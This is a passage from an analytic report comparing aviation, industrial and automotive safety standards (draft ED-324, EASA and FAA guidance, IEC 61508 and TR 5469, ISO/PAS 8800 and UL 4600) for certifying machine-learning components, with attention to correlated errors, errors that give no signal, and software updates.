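The draft does not clearly permit the lower two rows. According to one slide, manufacturers still need a functional hazard assessment and cannot use the standard if "the outcome" is above level C for an item. The draft permits all three rows if "the outcome" means the item's level after allocation, but only the first if it means the result of the hazard assessment itself. EASA adds that a learned part does not qualify for a lower level merely because it belongs to a larger system, so a manufacturer that wanted a lower level would need to demonstrate independence.

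The runway-alignment system from the FAA-sponsored study shows how demanding the last row is. Loss of steering and incorrect steering are both catastrophic, and the system gets the aircraft's position on the runway from three networks. To develop these at level C, the designers would need another source of position at level A, such as a receiver for a radio beam along the centreline. But an aircraft with such a receiver could steer without the networks. The networks would be most useful at an airport with no beam, but there the options would not let them steer alone.

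For a hazardous condition, two level C networks could in principle share the function without a conventional element. The manufacturer would have to show that the networks are independent, which is difficult because learned models tend to fail on the same inputs. The committee's slides include no requirement to measure how often two models are wrong on the same input.

### A correct model that makes errors

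The slides combine two ideas about error that are hard to reconcile. The first is that a deployed model is software and is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". The second is that safety in machine learning means "performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

A network can be correct and still make errors if its requirement allows them. Pai's network had to recognise at least 90% of sign images. A network that recognises 92% meets this requirement and is therefore correct, although it misses 8% of the images.

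Suppose that snow always covers half of one sign at a northern airport, and the network misses the sign in every image on every flight. Its average is still above 90%, so the network counts as correct. A fault tree that includes only hardware failures has no event for the miss. Engineers could add the network's average error rate, as Pai did, but that would greatly understate the risk at this airport.

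The draft allows a model to qualify with open problem reports, which record known defects that the manufacturer has not yet corrected. Once someone notices the error with the snowy sign, the manufacturer could file such a report and tell pilots not to rely on the warning there. Until then, the error can remain in an approved model.

### EASA's objectives and the FAA's test case

Both authorities accept applications before the standard is ready. EASA bases its approach on what it calls AI trustworthiness, which combines AI assurance, human factors and the mitigation of safety risks. It also sorts applications by how much people leave to the machine. Level 1 is assistance to a person, level 2 is teams of people and machines, and level 3 is advanced automation. These levels are separate from the DAL, so a level 1 system that only advises pilots could still need DAL C if bad advice could cause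 a major failure condition.

EASA will at first accept only learned components that do not need DAL A or B and that developers have trained offline on labelled data. Several of its objectives for them bear on repeated or hidden errors:

- Developers must give a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data than in tests. Such bounds usually assume that the new data resemble the test data, so they would not cover a sign design introduced after training.
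- They must test how the model responds to small disturbances and unusual conditions.
- They must document how they produced each version, from raw data to the deployed model, so that investigators can trace the cause of an error.
- The system must record data in service for safety monitoring and accident investigation. A recording of a missed sign looks like a recording of an empty taxiway, however, so someone still has to find the error.

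EASA has revised its guidance as its research has progressed. It managed a two-year project, funded by the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, to find practical ways of meeting the learning-assurance objectives. Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024, covers levels 1 and 2. EASA took comments on a proposed third issue until 12 August 2026. The EU's AI Act requires new aviation rules, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was worried ED-324 would arrive too late to support them.

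The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap calls for small steps, beginning with less critical functions. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The first approvals are for learned AI. Manufacturers and the agency agree on the evidence case by case, in documents called issue papers.

Collins Aerospace used this route for a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. It is at level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance. Being only one part of a larger program did not reduce the rigour required for the network.

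This was a favourable test case because engineers can check the network's output against the original algorithm, a reference that a pedestrian detector lacks. The agreement shows that existing procedures can accommodate a network, but it is weak evidence about networks that interpret camera images.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also describe a disagreement over what to examine. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for six properties and show that the deployed system meets them:

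| Property | What applicants must establish |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operational design domain |
| Expected error | How large the error is likely to be in use |
| Level of confidence | How sure the applicant can be, in statistical terms, of the calculated output |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
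| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs |

The FAA's approach makes sense for learned components, because a careful development process gives even less assurance about the result than it does for ordinary software. But none of the six properties directly measures whether errors cluster. The two pedestrian detectors that each missed 1% of frames, one at random and the other in gaps averaging a second, could have the same expected error.

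### Industry: AI inside and outside the safety function

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, contains very little about AI. Its software tables mark "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. This entry concerns AI that corrects faults while a system is running, so it is not a general ban on neural networks in safety functions. Developers can still use the technique if they justify the choice.

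A joint ISO and IEC committee addressed the subject more fully in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. As a technical report, it offers information but sets no requirements. It covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI tools for developing safety functions.

TR 5469 classifies a use of AI by its effect on the system and by whether engineers can show that the technology complies with safety standards. The effect can range from direct control of a safety function to none at all. In the chemical plant from the earlier examples, AI could have these roles:

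| Use of AI in the plant | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| A network decides when to close the reactor's feed valve | It performs the safety function |
| A network looks for signs that the valve is sticking but cannot move it | It supports the safety function |
| An AI tool helps to write the valve controller's program | It could introduce a mistake during development |
| A network adjusts the process to raise output | It could make the safety function act more often |
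| A separate network plans deliveries | None, if the separation is good enough |

The fourth use is easy to overlook because the network is outside the protection system. If the valve has to act once a year, protection that fails on one demand in 2,000 allows one accident every 2,000 years. If the network pushes the process closer to its limits and the valve has to act five times a year, the same protection allows one every 400 years. To restore the original level of safety, the operator would need protection that fails on only one demand in 10,000.

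TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop class I technology under existing standards. A small decision tree might qualify, because they can read every branch. For class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the necessary assurance. For class III, they know of no sufficient set of methods. A large vision network could fall into class II or III, depending on its task and the available evidence.

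Much of TR 5469 concerns protection against a learned component's errors. It describes conventional supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, mechanisms for switching to a backup, and redundancy with diverse models. It also warns that the behaviour of a model that continues to learn moves away from what engineers tested, and that such a model may give too much weight to common cases and overlook rare but critical ones.

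Requirements are due to follow in the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. According to BSI, Britain's national standards body, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. The third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples. Voting on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The new edition of IEC 61508 will define the three classes but leave the methods for AI to other documents. The AI material in the 2025 draft of the software part consists only of references to outside guidance. The draft's annex on "data driven systems" covers systems that engineers configure with parameters, and the annex's contents list has no entry for machine learning.

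The draft scope of Part 1 from IEC treats the classes as follows:

| Class | Application of IEC 61508 |
|---|---|
| I | Applies |
| II | Applies together with the additional requirements of TS 22440 |
| III | Not listed, although the hardware that runs the software can have a SIL |

The drafts are inconsistent about class III. The scope of the software part lists class III alongside class II and refers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 for both. The final text may resolve this. If the new edition appears before TS 22440, developers of class II software will have a standard that relies on requirements still in draft.

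The rule on hardware could also mislead buyers. Suppose the robot's gate switch is replaced by a camera and a neural network that detects people in the cage. A supplier could truthfully advertise a processor with SIL 3 hardware, but that rating would cover only failures of the chip. Even if the processor worked perfectly, the network could still fail every time to detect someone kneeling behind the robot.

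The hardware part from IEC adds requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures. These will help when two cameras share a faulty power supply, but are less likely to help when two networks have learned the same blind spot, because diagnostic self-tests look for equipment faults.

Published dates for the new edition conflict. The 61508 Association still expects a draft for voting in early 2026, but IEC circulated part of that draft in February 2025. According to the Albanian standards catalogue, the final text of the software part reached the approval stage on 1 June 2026. Catalogue entries since the November vote still list IEC Parts 1 and 3 as in development, so the association's forecast of early 2027 is plausible.

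### Cars: ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

ISO/PAS 8800 connects ISO 26262 with ISO 21448, because a learned component can cause harm either by malfunctioning or by not being good enough for its task. *ISO/PAS 8800道路车辆安全与人工智能认证* (天天值得买, 2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, describes the document's aim as preventing unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by functional insufficiencies, systematic failures or random hardware failures in the vehicle's AI elements. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to production road vehicles other than mopeds.

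The pedestrian detector could have all three problems. Its training may have left it poor at recognising people partly hidden by a parked car, which is a functional insufficiency. A programmer may have swapped the red and blue channels of the camera image, which is a systematic fault. Radiation may flip a bit in the memory that stores the weights, which is a random hardware failure.

The flipped bit shows why engineers need to analyse these causes together. The network keeps producing answers in the usual format, but one of its weights is wrong until the car reloads that weight. If the weight matters mainly for recognising people at night, the failure could stay hidden through weeks of daytime driving. A checksum, a short code calculated from all the weights, could reveal the change within seconds, but it would not reveal that the original weights were poor.

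ISO/PAS 8800 calls for safety requirements, suitable data, tests, safety analysis, monitoring in operation, and an argument that connects the evidence. It is a publicly available specification, a type of ISO document that committees can issue faster than a full standard. It sets no universal limit on a neural network's error rate, so a carmaker must derive and justify its own limit.

UL 4600 covers self-driving vehicles more broadly. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, published the first edition in April 2020. Its principal author was Koopman, who objects to single points of failure in ISO 26262 designs. The aviation committee drew on UL 4600 for ED-324. Developers must write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. UL 4600 lists subjects that the argument has to address, including redundancy, machine learning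 and maintenance, but does not prescribe a design or a pass mark.

Developers must also choose measurements that would reveal, during operation, whether part of the safety argument is wrong. For example, a safety case might assume that the network never fails to detect a pedestrian for more than half a second. The developers could compare the network's output with data from other sensors and count longer gaps. This is one of the more direct ways to deal with persistent errors, but it works only if the developers think of the measurement and the other sensors detect the pedestrian.

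### Are the limits too strict?

EASA justifies its initial ban on DAL A and B by citing limited experience with learned components and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering body IET, says that there are no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI, and that AI methods differ so much from those in conventional standards that developers need other kinds of safety argument. It advises a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large.

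The time needed for testing also supports a limit near level C. With 1,000 systems running continuously, a manufacturer could demonstrate the failure rate allowed for a major condition in about two weeks, but would need more than three years for a hazardous condition and more than three centuries for a catastrophic one. Above level C, a manufacturer must rely more on understanding the component, which is hardest when its behaviour comes from training.

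The opposing argument is that caution can also harm people. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that separate American and European procedures could delay safety improvements or make them too expensive. Their examples are systems that detect obstacles and systems that find casualties in difficult conditions. They do not call for an end to the cap. Their employers would benefit from easier approval, but the concern is reasonable.

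Suppose helicopter crews without assistance hit an unseen wire once in a million flight hours, and a learned warning system detects 80% of the wires they miss. If the crews stay as alert as before, accidents fall to one in five million hours. If they come to rely on the system and overlook twice as many wires, accidents still fall, to one in 2.5 million hours. The benefit disappears only if they overlook five times as many. A rule requiring near-perfect detection would exclude this system and prevent the improvement.

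Such a system may still be acceptable under the present cap because the crew remains responsible for avoiding wires. Engineers might class a missed warning as major or less. They would need to test whether crews stay alert, since the 737 MAX showed that a wrong assumption about pilots can make a failure condition look less severe than it is.

A better objection is that the cap treats very different networks alike. A network like Collins's altitude adviser takes four numbers as input. If each number has 100 possible values, there are 100 million combinations, and at a thousandth of a second each, a computer could compare every answer with the original algorithm's in about 28 hours. No comparable test exists for a network that takes a camera image with a million pixels. A fixed limit at level C is therefore hard to justify for a small network with a known correct answer, but it is reasonable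 for one that has to recognise people or runways, until developers have better evidence than average error rates. The FAA's case-by-case procedure leaves more room for this distinction than EASA's initial position does.

### Gaps that remain

Each group of documents covers some of the problems that learned components create, but the coverage is uneven:

| Problem | Aviation: draft ED-324, EASA and FAA guidance | Industry: TR 5469, draft TS 22440, third edition of IEC 61508 | Cars: ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 |
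|---|---|---|---|
| No complete specification | Requirements for performance and data fill part of the gap | TR 5469 describes partial solutions | Requirements for data, and a safety argument |
| Acceptable error rate | Each project sets a threshold | TR 5469 discusses metrics. SIL calculations cover only random hardware failures. | Each company sets and defends its own |
| Errors that several models share | General rules on independence, but no stated limit on joint errors | TR 5469 discusses diverse models but sets no limit | Analysis of dependent failures, but no general limit |
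| Errors that give no signal | Data recording, but no stated limit on how long an error may last | Supervision functions and switching to a backup | Monitoring in operation, with measurements that the company chooses |
| Updates after release | Analysis of each change, with new evidence where needed | IEC 61508's rules on modifications, written for conventional software | The company has to keep its safety argument valid |
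| Models that learn in use | Outside the first issue of ED-324 | TR 5469 warns that earlier tests lose their value | No general route to acceptance |
| General-purpose models | Probably outside the first issue of ED-324 | Depends on the class. No specific route for class III. | The company has to make its own argument |

General-purpose models, such as large language models, are a poor fit for these standards. They learn mostly from data that people have not labelled, but the first issue of ED-324 covers only training on labelled examples. EASA also expects a record of the whole process from raw data to the finished model. An aircraft maker that buys access to a language model may not be able to get this record from the supplier. The supplier may also change the model at any time, unless the contract fixes a version.

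The missing limits on duration matter most for software updates. Aviation's rule for latent failures offers a possible model, because it restricts how much of the time a hidden failure may be present. Suppose a carmaker releases four updates a year, and one in 20 introduces an error that repeats in every car. If each error lasts 56 days, as long as Waymo's school-bus error remained after the first known incident, the result is:

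4 × 1/20 × 56 = 11.2 days a year, or about 3% of the time

This is about 30 times the 1/1000 that the FAA accepts for a significant latent failure. To meet that limit, the carmaker would have to find and remove each error within two days, or introduce an error in only about one of every 600 updates. It could also add an independent safeguard that still works when the error is present. None of the documents sets such a limit for learned components, although a company could adopt one in its own safety case.
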